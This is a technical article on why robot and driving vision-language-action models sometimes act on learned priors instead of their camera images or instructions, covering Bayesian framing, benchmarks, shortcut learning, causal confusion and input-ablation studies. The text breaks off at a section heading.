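# When strong priors override observations in embodied and robotic foundation models

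## What it means for a prior to override an observation

Many robots and self-driving vehicles now run on large neural networks that engineers first train on web text and images and then adapt to produce movements. These movements should depend on all of the network's inputs, which are camera images, an instruction in words and often readings of the machine's own position or speed. Often, though, the network produces the movement that was usual in its training data, even when the current image or instruction plainly calls for a different one. Researchers describe this as a learned prior overriding an observation. The problem is older than robot foundation models, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from work on systems that answer questions about pictures.

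### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language model (VLM) is a pretrained network that takes images and text and produces text. In robotics, a policy is a function that maps inputs to actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy, usually built on a VLM, that turns images, an instruction and often the machine's own state into actions or a trajectory. The usual notation is p(a | v, l, s), where a is the action, v the images, l the language and s the machine's state.

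Designers start from a VLM because robot data are scarce, while captioned web images number in the billions. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes the common design. A vision encoder turns each camera image into a few hundred vectors, or tokens. The backbone, in open models typically a transformer with 2 to 7 billion parameters, processes the image tokens together with the instruction's tokens. An action head then converts the result into movement. In RT-2 and OpenVLA, two earlier VLAs, the backbone's own language head serves as the action head and emits actions as tokens, much as it would emit words. Most current VLAs add an action expert, a smaller network that starts from random noise and refines it over a few steps into a continuous motion. The VLA π0, for example, has a backbone of 3 billion parameters and an action expert of 300 million.

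A VLA usually outputs a sequence of movements called an action chunk, which *AdaVLA* (2026) defines as a matrix of H future time steps by D action dimensions. In *ELMO* (2026), a small VLA called SmolVLA predicts 50 steps and executes ten of them before it processes a new image. If someone moves an object during those ten steps, the arm reacts late because the model has not yet processed a new image, so the delay is not a sign of a strong prior.

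Training is mostly imitation. A person steers the robot through a task, the system records images and actions, and the network learns to reproduce the recorded actions from the inputs. This objective doesn't specify which input the action should depend on, and in some cases it provably favours a shortcut.

A robot arm's policy typically receives the instruction, the joint positions and one or more camera views, often including one from the wrist. Most VLAs get only the current frame. Adding earlier frames risks what *Physical AI* calls causal confusion, in which the policy copies the behaviour that the past frames imply and fails to react to the present one.

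Driving models nearly always receive some history. The policy in *SteerVLA* (2026) takes as input the current front-camera image, the vehicle's recent speeds and headings, and a route command such as "turn left in 50 m". The prompt in *DriveWorld-VLA* (2026) contains six camera views, position and velocity, two seconds of past motion, a command, and a request for a trajectory covering the next three seconds. Driving models usually output waypoints, which are positions the vehicle should reach at fixed future times.

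Two benchmarks come up often. LIBERO is a set of simulated manipulation tasks for fine-tuning and testing robot arms. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that LIBERO's standard test tasks match the training demonstrations. nuScenes is a collection of 1,000 driving scenes recorded with six cameras, lidar and radar. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of scoring a driving model. Open-loop evaluation compares the predicted path with the one a human driver took, often as an average distance in metres. Closed-loop evaluation lets the model's actions change what happens next, usually in a simulator. The difference matters for priors because the recorded history in an open-loop test may already contain the human driver's reaction, such as the start of braking, so a model can score well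 by continuing that motion without using the camera.

### Bayes' rule as the standard

A prior is a learned expectation about the right action or answer that does not depend on the decisive part of the current observation. An override occurs when a clear observation warrants a different action but the model still acts on the prior. These definitions depend largely on the words "decisive" and "clear", which Bayes' rule makes precise.

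Suppose a vehicle has to settle whether a stopped car stands in its lane. Let x mean "car", y "no car" and o the camera image. Then

p(x | o) / p(y | o) = [p(o | x) / p(o | y)] × [p(x) / p(y)]

The last factor is the prior odds. The factor before it, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more probable this image is with a car there than without one. Take an invented rate of one stopped car per thousand stretches of this road. A sharp daylight image of a car might be 100,000 times more probable if a car is really there. The odds then come to about 100 to 1 in favour of the car, and the rarity of stopped cars hardly matters any more. In dense fog, a grey smudge might be only twice as probable with a car as without, which leaves the odds at about 1 to 500. Relying on the prior is correct in the fog and wrong in daylight. (What the vehicle should then do also depends on costs. A collision is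 so much worse than a needless slowdown that even a small chance of one is a reason to brake.)

Wu, Niu and colleagues make a similar point about VLMs in *LanP*. If language priors are too weak, a model struggles in scenes where visual information alone is insufficient, so removing priors altogether would be a poor aim.

For a robot policy, Fang and colleagues write the rule as p(a | o, l) ∝ p(a | o) · p(l | a, o), where o is the image and l the instruction. The first term is what the scene alone suggests, and the second measures how well the instruction fits each action. The same form covers other cases. Split whatever the model receives into the decisive part d and the remainder r:

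p(a | d, r) ∝ p(a | r) · p(d | a, r)

The prior is p(a | r). An override is an output that stays close to p(a | r) even though d is nearly incompatible with the action the prior favors. The rule can be used to evaluate a VLA's outputs even if the VLA does not compute these terms separately.

Testing for an override requires cases where prior and observation clearly disagree. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) sets conditions for such cases, using human judgement as the reference. The question alone must make the expected answer highly probable and the true answer improbable. Adding the image must reverse this and shift the whole distribution of answers by more than a set amount. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) scores the outcome by a margin, which is the model's raw score, or logit, for the answer the image supports minus its logit for the answer the prior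 supports. If the margin is negative on a clear image, the prior has overridden the observation.

### The forms of override

A language prior is an expectation based on which words usually appear together, regardless of what the image shows. For example, a VLM might answer "yellow" when asked the colour of the banana in a photo of an unripe green one.

In an instruction shortcut, the model responds to an instruction with the place or motion that went with it in training, even after the object has moved. For example, a household robot trained only with the mug beside the sink still reaches for the sink when told to "pick up the mug", although the mug is now on the table.

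The equivalent in driving is the ego-state prior, where a model extrapolates from the car's speed, past path and route command without using the camera. If the car has been travelling straight at 50 km/h, the model plans to continue straight at that speed for the next three seconds, even when a lorry is blocking the lane.

Belief inertia is an agent's persistence in an earlier belief after feedback has contradicted it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong et al., 2026) illustrates it with a planning agent in a simulated household. The agent needs a knife, and feedback from the environment reports one on the table in front of it. In its next reasoning step, the agent still states that it has to find a knife, and it searches elsewhere. The paper's agents receive all observations as text, so errors in visual perception cannot explain this behavior.

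The scene shortcut also counts as a prior overriding an observation, even though the robot is following its camera image, because a learned link between scene and task replaces the evidence of what the person is asking for. A familiar scene triggers the task usually performed there, even when the instruction is for a different one. For example, a robot that has always put the bowl in the drawer of one particular kitchen is told "hand me the spoon" and picks up the bowl. The camera image is a good observation of the kitchen, but it contains no evidence about which of the possible tasks the person wants now. Only the instruction does, so the instruction is the decisive part d and the image falls into the remainder r. Fang and colleagues trace the habit to the way people collect robot data. A given layout permits many tasks, but demonstrations cover only a few of them, and the network learns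 to associate the layout with those few.

Saying only that models "ignore vision", or only that they "ignore language", therefore misses half the cases. The same failure can also have either of two causes. When the arm reaches for the mug's old place by the sink, the word "mug" may have triggered that motion, or the familiar kitchen may have. Researchers can distinguish these causes only by moving objects and changing instructions separately.

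### Neighbouring failures

In a perception failure, the network never encodes the relevant fact. The resulting behavior can look identical to an override. But if the network hasn't encoded the mug's new position, reaching for the old one is the right choice under Bayes' rule, given the evidence it did encode.

Distinguishing a model that overrides what it observed from one that never registered it requires examining the model's internal state. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested how well VLMs count using 197 pairs of images, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, gave the right count for 138 of the ordinary images and 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it repeated the old count after the edit. The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read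 the count from the network's internal state at each layer. In 49.8 percent of the answers that followed the prior, a reliable probe at some intermediate layer assigned the true count a probability above one half. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the share was 62.5 percent. This is evidence that, in roughly half of these errors, the network had encoded the true count and still answered from the prior. The probes don't settle whether the same happened in the rest.

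*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) provides stronger evidence for the same conclusion. Across ten VLMs, the visual signal was about as strong when the model followed the image as when it followed the prior, with ratios between 0.81 and 1.20. A probe could read "blue" from the internal state just as well when the final answer was "yellow". But a probe only shows that information is present, and later layers may be unable to use it. To test this, Zhou and colleagues copied internal states from the run on the edited image into the run on the ordinary one. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the copied state had little effect on the answer scores until about three quarters of the way through the network.

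A model can also fail to use evidence when no strong prior opposes it. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) tested VLMs on questions that could refer to more than one visible object. The models gave a single answer in at least 95.8 percent of cases, and four of five models often did so even when told to list the candidates first. This failure is not an override, because no answer from the prior competes with an observed one.

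Hallucination and override overlap but are not the same. A hallucinated statement describes something the input does not support, and strong language priors are one cause. Override requires evidence that contradicts the prior. A caption that invents a fork in a dark corner of the picture, where nothing contradicts it, is therefore a hallucination but not an override. Override differs from ordinary loss of robustness in the direction of the errors. A policy under unfamiliar lighting or a new camera angle tends to fail in scattered ways, whereas an overriding prior pulls the errors towards one predictable answer.

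If the mug in the earlier example is fully lit on the table but the gripper closes on the bare spot beside the sink, the cause could be override or a perception failure, and a probe for the mug's position can help decide between them. If the gripper closes at some arbitrary point because the tablecloth is new, the policy lacks robustness.

A stopped car on a usually empty road is harder to judge, because the visual evidence gets stronger as the vehicle approaches. At 300 metres the car may cover only a few pixels, so the expectation of a clear road can reasonably influence the model, but at 40 metres in daylight it should have no influence. If the model plans a path through the car but identifies the car when asked, the network has encoded the car and something else has determined the path, perhaps the usual emptiness of the road or the vehicle's own steady speed. If the model cannot report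 the car, a perception failure is more likely. Braking for a car that does not exist would be a hallucination.

### From blind question answering to current multimodal models

The early cases came from visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. By 2017 and 2018, researchers knew that a model could score well without using the image, because the wording of a question often gives away the likely answer. As one remedy, Goyal and colleagues built a balanced dataset in 2017, and Luo and colleagues later followed its design. The problem persisted in later models. In *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, Lin (2024) found that a "blind" language model, which ignores the image, could sometimes beat every earlier method on vision-language tests.

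Text-only models have the same weakness, with the prompt in place of the image. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. Four of the eleven winning tasks were categorised as "strong prior". In one, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including a misspelling such as "prios" for "priors"; larger models corrected the error more often. Another redefines π as 462 and then asks a question that depends on the new value. The organisers attributed the results to larger models relying more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. But when Wei, Kim and colleagues tested models of up to 540 billion parameters in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, performance on some of the tasks recovered at larger scale.

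ViLP, a benchmark by Luo and colleagues, has 300 questions with three images each. One image fits the expected answer and two contradict it. Image generators produced the unusual scenes. People scored 98 percent on the contradicting images, GPT-4o 66 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 70 percent. Without any image, GPT-4o got 92 percent of the expected answers right and none of the contradicting ones, so the questions do evoke the intended prior. In one comparison, all four models answered "flamingo" for a pink tiger on one leg, which is an override or something very like it. But not every error was an override. Three of the models answered "octagonal" for a twelve-sided moon, where the prior answer was "round", so they had misjudged the shape.

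Those models dated from 2024, and many of the scenes were impossible. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, October 2026) addresses both limits. Its benchmark contains 4,500 images, some photographic and some synthetic, of rare but real situations. In one, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that equals 114. When asked what the boy wrote, most of the models answered 114. The paper also drops the assumption that all models share the same priors, after finding that they agree on less than 80 percent of items. Each model first answers without the image, which reveals its own prior. The researchers discard the items it answers correctly at this stage, then add the image and measure how often the model repeats its first answer, a share they call the prior adherence rate.

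Because accuracy uses the same remaining items, subtraction gives the share of errors that did not follow the prior:

| Model | Repeats its prior answer (%) | Correct (%) | Other error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0 | 69.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 28.6 | 68.0 | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4 | 65.9 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.0 | 54.9 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.4 | 34.5 | 10.1 |
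| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 63.2 | 28.8 | 8.0 |

Every question has four options, so if errors were spread randomly across the three wrong ones, about a third would match the prior answer. For GPT-5.5, about 86 percent do. Some of these errors may still be perception failures in which the model fell back on its prior, but a general loss of accuracy would not produce this pattern.

In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate of prior adherence falls steadily from 63 percent at 3 billion parameters to 37 percent at 72 billion, and most of the other open families tested by Ma and colleagues show a similar decline. These results do not support their conclusion that adherence does not improve with scale, but they do show that large models still have a group of items on which the image barely changes the answer. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a prompt for step-by-step reasoning raised adherence from 42.7 to 47.7 percent, while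 an instruction to focus on the image lowered it only to 40.6 percent. All three commercial models in the table have since had stronger successors, so the figures probably overstate the problem in current frontier models.

The prior does not always override the observation, even in small models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) asked five VLMs what is normally true of an object while showing them an altered picture of it. Accuracy fell from 86–96 percent without a conflict to 18–56 percent with one, because the models reported what the picture showed instead of what is normally true. They answered questions about the visible content of the same altered pictures well. Whether a model follows its prior or the picture evidently depends on the kind of fact and the wording of the question, so a single benchmark score cannot show which it will follow in general.

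Backbone size is relevant to robots because open VLAs use VLMs of a few billion parameters, and in Ma and colleagues' results, models with 2 to 7 billion parameters repeat their prior answer on 51 to 67 percent of the conflict items. These rates may not carry over to robots, since a multiple-choice answer is not a movement and training on demonstrations changes the backbone. That training also adds expectations that no VLM had before, about where the mug stands, what people do in this kitchen and how fast the car was going a second ago.

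## Why imitation learning can reward ignoring an input

Imitation learning scores a policy by how closely it reproduces recorded actions, averaged over the whole dataset. An input improves that score only to the extent that it provides information about the action that the other inputs lack. In many robot datasets, the instruction adds little because the scene already shows which task to do. The camera likewise adds little on average in many driving logs, because the car's speed and route command already predict its path. Researchers have formalized both observations as mathematical arguments, but they state some of these more strongly than the mathematics supports.

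### When the scene gives away the instruction

Suppose that training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions. With enough capacity and data, the lowest average loss a policy can reach is the conditional entropy of the action, which is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the policy has its inputs. This is H(a | v, l) for a policy that receives images and an instruction, and H(a | v) for one that receives only images. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, start from the difference, which is the conditional mutual information between action and instruction:

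I(a; l | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, l)

Mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity measures how much the action reveals about the instruction:

I(a; l | v) = H(l | v) − H(l | v, a)

Instructions come from a finite list, so H(l | v, a) cannot be negative. Dropping it gives the bound:

I(a; l | v) ≤ H(l | v)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known, and it does not depend on the actions. If it is at most ε, the best loss with vision alone is at most ε higher than the best loss with both inputs.

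Take a kitchen in which 95 percent of the demonstrations carry the instruction "put the bowl in the drawer" and 5 percent carry "hand me the spoon". Then

H(l | v) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

A policy without the instruction therefore loses at most 0.29 bits per example on average in this kitchen, compared with at most 1 bit if the two tasks were equally common. If the tasks need different movements, a vision-only policy that matches their frequencies loses 0.07 bits on each bowl example but 4.3 bits on each spoon example. If it always chooses the likelier movement, it is right 95 percent of the time and wrong whenever someone asks for the spoon.

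Xu and colleagues expect H(l | v), the uncertainty about the instruction given the image, to be close to zero in most robot datasets. A demonstration contains many frames but only one instruction, and frames from different tasks rarely look alike. For example, once the arm is halfway to a spoon, the image shows which task the robot is doing. If two tasks are equally likely in the first 10 of 200 frames and the image identifies the task in the rest, H(l | v) averages only 0.05 bits per frame, even though the robot's choice of task depends entirely on those first 10 frames.

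The way laboratories pool their data strengthens the link between scene and task. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many separately recorded sub-datasets. Each sub-dataset tends to have its own rooms, camera positions and tasks. The paper models two equally large sub-datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints, and assumes that task u and viewpoint w are independent within each. It then derives

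2 I(u; w) / [H(u) + H(w)] = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the task and viewpoint entropies inside the two sub-datasets. If each has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the ratio is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task. If each has eight equally likely tasks and eight equally likely viewpoints, C is 12 and the ratio falls to 0.25. But I(u; w) itself is 1 bit in both cases, because the viewpoint still reveals which sub-dataset a frame came from. Variety within a sub-dataset only dilutes that bit. Removing it takes overlap, with both sub-datasets containing the same tasks or the same viewpoints in similar proportions.

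Xing and colleagues also produced the extreme case on a real robot. They fine-tuned the VLA π0 on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and demonstrations of another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction with the camera at viewpoint A, the model carried out the first.

### The prior and the fit term under biased data

The factorisation of a policy by Bayes' rule shows where this bias enters. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, write it in full:

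p(a | v, l) = p(a | v) · p(l | a, v) / p(l | v)

As in Fang and colleagues' version, p(a | v) is the vision-conditioned action prior and p(l | a, v) is the fit term. The denominator is the same for every action, so it only rescales the result.

In the 95-to-5 kitchen, the prior gives the bowl movement a probability of 0.95, but an exact fit term would fully correct this. Nobody in the data reaches for the bowl after "hand me the spoon", so the fit term is zero for the bowl movement, and the product of the prior and the fit term selects the spoon. Biased data therefore do not make the correct conditional policy ignore the instruction.

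However, a trained network only approximates the fit term, and it has few spoon examples to learn from. The prior odds are 19 to 1 against the spoon. If the learned fit term favours the spoon by 5 to 1, the policy still gives the spoon a probability of only 5/24, or about 21 percent. The policy is more likely than not to choose the spoon, as instructed, only when the fit term favours it by more than 19 to 1.

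When each scene comes with a single instruction, p(l | a, v) and p(l | v) are both 1 for that instruction, so the fit term has no effect and the policy reduces to the prior. Lian and colleagues call this information collapse, and their training method adds a term that favours actions informative about the instruction. For an instruction that never occurred in that scene, both probabilities are zero, their ratio is undefined, and the training loss does not constrain the policy's response. A network that would follow the new instruction has the same loss as one that would repeat the old task, so the policy's behaviour depends on pretraining, architecture and the course of training.

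Xu and colleagues go further and conclude that the trained policy becomes vision-only, because such a policy is simpler and its loss is at most ε higher. The bound establishes only that the increase in loss is small, so their conclusion also requires training to favor simplicity strongly enough to outweigh that increase. *APT* (2026) repeats the bound but makes a more specific assumption, attributing the shortcut to joint training of the pretrained VLM with an action expert that starts from random weights. Another possible factor, according to Fang and colleagues, is that a few dozen language tokens compete with hundreds or thousands of visual ones.

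The cost is not always negligible. When Lian and colleagues trained on two large real-robot datasets, the action loss was 0.13 without the instruction and 0.08 with it. They describe these values as comparable, yet the instruction removed more than a third of the loss. (The figures come from flow matching, a squared-error objective, so they do not convert into bits.)

### The loss decomposition for driving

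The same inequality is of no use for the camera. It would bound the camera's contribution by the uncertainty about the image given ego state and command, and that uncertainty is enormous. Park and Shim (2026), in *Grounding Driving VLA via Inverse Kinematics*, found that the route command accounted for only about 0.3 percent of the variance in image features three seconds later. Their argument concerns the target path instead, which they write as

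T = T₀(e, c) + z · Δ(v, e, c) + ξ

The default path T₀ depends only on the ego state e and the command c. The indicator z is 1 in frames where the camera shows a reason to depart from the default, and 0 elsewhere. Δ is the correction such a frame needs, and ξ is noise with mean zero. If q is the share of frames with z = 1, the squared-error loss is

L = (1 − q) L₀ + q L₁

where L₀ is the average loss in default frames and L₁ the average loss in the others.

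Now split the model's output into two parts. Let f̄(e, c) be its average over default frames with the same ego state and command, and let f̃(v, e, c) be the remainder, which varies with the image. In default frames the target does not depend on the image. The cross terms average to zero, and for a given e and c this leaves

L₀ = |T₀ − f̄|² + E|f̃|² + E|ξ|²

In default frames, any variation with the image therefore adds error, which pushes f̃ towards zero. Only the term q L₁ trains the model to respond to the image.

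Suppose 2 percent of frames need a correction of 5 metres. A model that always outputs the default path adds 25 square metres of squared error in those frames, but only 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 square metres to the mean over all frames. The best possible model that ignores the input would shift every path by 0.1 metres towards the correction, which lowers the mean to 0.49. On a benchmark that reports average distance, the default path adds only 0.1 metres of error, so a model that never reacts to an obstacle can score almost as well as one that always does.

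Park and Shim estimated q on the 6,019 validation frames of nuScenes. For each frame, they extrapolated the car's motion for three seconds at constant speed and turning rate, and counted the frame as vision-critical if the extrapolated path differed from the human driver's by more than a threshold distance on average. The share of vision-critical frames was 9.8 percent at a threshold of 5 metres and 58.4 percent at 1 metre. Their main figure is 30 percent because they set the threshold at 2.14 metres to capture the 30 percent of frames with the largest differences.

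None of these shares is tiny, but the method probably overstates how often the camera is needed, because a turn that the route command already announces also departs from constant motion. Park and Shim trained a model without visual input, and its average error on this 30 percent of frames was only 0.37 metres. Ego state and text evidently predicted most of what the simple extrapolation missed. So q may be small, as assumed in the argument, but the published estimates do not establish that it is.

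### Why blindness is not the optimum

Park and Shim describe blind planning as a "loss-optimal shortcut rather than a training failure". The decomposition does not support that wording. With unlimited data and capacity, the minimiser of squared error is the average path given all the inputs:

f*(v, e, c) = T₀(e, c) + E[z · Δ | v, e, c]

If the image shows whether a correction is needed, f* outputs the default path in default frames and the corrected path in the rest. Its f̃ is zero in every frame where the decomposition penalises it, so f* minimises both L₀ and L₁. If the image is ambiguous, f* makes a partial correction, such as 2.5 metres when the car is equally likely to need 5 metres or none.

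The price of ignoring the camera is

E[Var(f*(v, e, c) | e, c)]

which measures how much the best prediction varies among images that share the same ego state and command. This is zero only if the image says nothing about the average path. In the worked example, with images that always reveal the hazard, it is 0.49 square metres. A smaller q shrinks the price, but as long as q is above zero and the image is informative, a model that uses the camera has the lower loss.

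Park and Shim's results also indicate that ignoring the camera is not optimal. Their redesigned model, which has to decode the path from visual features, had an average error of 0.06 metres on nuScenes, against 0.31 for the model without visual input. Some driving VLAs also learn to use the images. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) masked the inputs of AlpaMayo-1.5 and OpenREAD, and found that their trajectories depended mainly on the images and the ego history together.

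The decomposition shows a weak learning signal, but concluding that the model will ignore the input requires a further assumption about capacity, data or optimisation.

A network might be too small to recognise rare hazards without losing accuracy elsewhere. In the example, perfect corrections reduce the mean squared error by 0.5 square metres. An extra squared error of 0.51 square metres in the other 98 percent of frames, equivalent to about 0.7 metres per frame, would cancel that reduction.

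The training data might contain too few frames that need a correction. A log of 10,000 frames would contain 200, spread over stopped lorries, cyclists, roadworks and much else, and a network could memorise them without learning a general response to obstacles. Regularisation, which penalises complex solutions, could also outweigh the small gain from learning that response.

Optimisation is perhaps the most plausible reason a network learns to ignore an input, since gradient descent does not treat all useful inputs equally. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separately varied how well a feature predicts the label and how easily a network can extract it. Both affected which features the network used, so a network could rely too heavily on an easy feature and too little on a more predictive one. In driving, a car's speed is easier to extract than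 the presence of a stopped lorry, because the speed is supplied as a number and the lorry has to be recognised from pixels.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) gives a starker example in a linear classification task. One feature determined the label perfectly, while a shortcut feature matched the label in 90 percent of training examples. When the shortcut's numerical scale was large enough, gradient training with log-loss produced a model that depended more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature. According to the paper, this happens because such training tends to find the classifier with the widest margin between classes. Training loss approached zero even on examples where the shortcut was wrong, so a low loss did not prove that the model relied mainly on the right feature.

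How a network combines its inputs can also affect whether it ignores one. When deep linear networks are trained jointly on two kinds of input, they may go through a long phase of learning from only one. This phase lasts longer when the inputs merge in a later layer, and the imbalance can become permanent in networks with more parameters than the data require.

These arguments are only about the network's output, so they don't show whether the network has encoded the stopped lorry. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) points out the same gap in earlier work on ego-state shortcuts.

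### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Imitation learning had a version of this problem well before VLAs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can achieve a low training loss by predicting braking from the light, even though the light is an effect of braking. On the road, the network fails to brake for a pedestrian because no human driver is there to brake and turn on the light. Causal confusion is the mistake of treating something that accompanies the expert's action as its cause.

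To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observations in several simulated control tasks. In the video game Pong, the policy with this extra input had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations but scored worse when it played. They also reproduce a comparison between two driving policies with identical architectures in the game GTA-V:

| Input | Perplexity on held-out data | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
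|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's past path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without it | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the policy given the past path predicted the human driver better, but it drove worse. Collision counts varied widely between runs, but the other driving measures show the same pattern.

The past path is misleading because it reflects the human driver's reactions in the recordings but the policy's own actions on the road. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a car at a red light. A policy that always repeats the previous action makes one mistake in the recording, when the light turns green. When the same policy drives the car, the car stays stopped forever.

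Researchers call this failure the inertia problem, or more generally the copycat problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) classifies it as a form of causal confusion in which the previous action is the misleading correlate. Withholding past actions may not prevent it, because a network can infer them from earlier frames. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) reports that copycat policies have low loss on both training and validation data. They are therefore not overfitting in the usual sense, and a larger validation set from the same drivers would not expose them.

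Wen and colleagues also state when training will favor a copycat policy, a kind of condition that the driving argument leaves out. A changepoint is a frame where the expert's action departs from what past actions predict. If a copycat policy has a squared error of one at every changepoint and zero elsewhere, its average loss equals the share of frames that are changepoints. Training will favor it over the policy that drives best if that policy's imitation error is larger than this share. The best-driving policy can have an error this large because demonstrations are noisy, the network is imperfect, or matching the recorded action is not the same as driving well.

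In the 2 percent example, a blind policy that always follows the default path has a mean squared error of 0.5 square metres. A policy that handles every hazard but is typically 0.8 metres off in all frames has an error of 0.64, so the blind policy has the lower imitation loss. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is not fully rigorous, since some other setting of the network might beat both policies. A network that continued the past motion in ordinary frames and used the camera at changepoints would beat both. Their condition therefore predicts a copycat only where training fails to find that combination.

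Researchers still disagree about whether causal confusion is the cause. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, note that some earlier work rejected this explanation and blamed covariate shift, the change in inputs that occurs when a policy acts on its own. The two accounts are partly compatible, because de Haan and colleagues had presented causal confusion as a harmful effect of such a shift.

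Guo and colleagues also add a small correction network to a frozen VLA and train it on the difference between a human operator's action and the VLA's action. If the correction network also receives the VLA's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly. They prove that its training problem is then equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch, however much data is available. A perfect solution would still control the robot correctly. In practice, a small network trained on few corrections has to relearn what the VLA had already learned, so even here the failure depends on limited capacity and data.

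### Predictions for experiments

If the information bound describes real training, removing the instruction should sharply lower success only where a scene has several tasks. The Goal suite of LIBERO directly tests this because its ten tasks share one scene, so a vision-only policy has to guess and should succeed about one time in ten. Lian and colleagues measured a success rate of 9.8 percent on this suite, compared with at least 86 percent on the other three.

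For driving, the loss decomposition implies that removing the camera should barely change the average open-loop error, because most of the added error should fall in the few frames where the car departs from its default path. Because of causal confusion, a model given its motion history should also perform better on recorded drives than in closed-loop tests, where it should tend to brake late or remain stopped. The mistakes should be predictable in both fields, with the robot performing the scene's usual task and the car continuing its recent motion. Testing a model on a scene with one fact changed should therefore reveal more than another average over familiar scenes.

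The possible causes also differ in how extra training data should affect overrides. Collecting more demonstrations in the same proportions leaves H(l | v) and q unchanged but supplies more examples of the rare cases. If a scarcity of these examples is the cause, overrides should become less frequent as the dataset grows. If optimisation is the cause, they may persist until engineers change the weighting of the rare cases, the initialisation or the architecture. If a scene has only appeared with one instruction, more copies of the same pairing should not help.

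## Training and running policies without the camera or the instruction

Researchers test how much a model needs its camera or its instruction by taking that input away, either before training or after it.

### What each experiment can show

Some researchers train a model without camera images or without the instruction, then compare its score with that of a model trained on all the inputs. The difference measures how much the missing input adds on that benchmark. If the scores match, a model can do equally well on the benchmark without that input. The comparison does not show whether the full model uses the input, because the two models have different weights.

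Other researchers remove the input only when running a trained model, which tests that particular model. If its plans barely change when the camera images go blank, the images were contributing little to those plans. A large change is harder to interpret, since a network trained on photographs has never processed a uniformly grey image. It may fail because the image is unfamiliar rather than because it lacks information it needed.

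The two experiments can give very different results on the Object suite of LIBERO. Lian and colleagues trained a policy without instructions, and it succeeded in 99.6 percent of trials. *DeRail* (2026), a study of robots whose instructions change partway through a task, replaced every instruction to already trained policies with "remain still". The success rate of the VLA π0 fell from 98.8 to 30.2 percent. A policy can therefore solve this suite without instructions, but π0 does respond to the ones it gets.

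### Ego state alone on nuScenes

Driving baselines that use no camera input are older than most driving VLAs. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) trained a three-layer network on 21 numbers: the car's positions and headings in four past frames, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The network's planned paths were off by 0.29 metres on average, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a planner that uses cameras as well as ego state.

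The command revealed part of the answer, because the researchers set it to "turn left" whenever the human driver's car moved more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds. Without the command, the error was 0.35 metres. Zhai and colleagues called their model an "impractical toy" and attributed its good score to the benchmark's metrics.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) retrained the small network without the past path, because a human driver had produced it, and the network's path error was still only 0.35 metres. They also fed blank images to the trained VAD. Its ability to detect objects fell to zero, but its path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. They attribute such results largely to the data, since 73.9 percent of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead.

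VAD still made some use of the images. With blank images, its collision rate rose from 0.33 to 0.54 percent, and the share of its paths that crossed a curb rose from 2.47 to 3.71 percent. On the curb measure, which Li and colleagues introduced, the blind network also did worse (2.93 percent) than UniAD, another camera-based planner (1.59 percent).

Halving the speed reported to VAD raised its path error to 3.19 metres, a much larger effect than blanking its cameras had. This is weaker evidence of an override than it seems, because a speedometer is normally the best source of information about speed, and any planner that trusts a false reading will misjudge where the car will be. The size of the effect also depends on the measure. When Tang, Feng and colleagues repeated the test in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, halving the speed raised VAD's nuScenes error from 0.61 to 3.05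 metres. In the closed-loop simulator Bench2Drive, the same change lowered its driving score only from 44.35 to 41.22, though setting the speed to zero lowered it to 14.63.

### DriveMind

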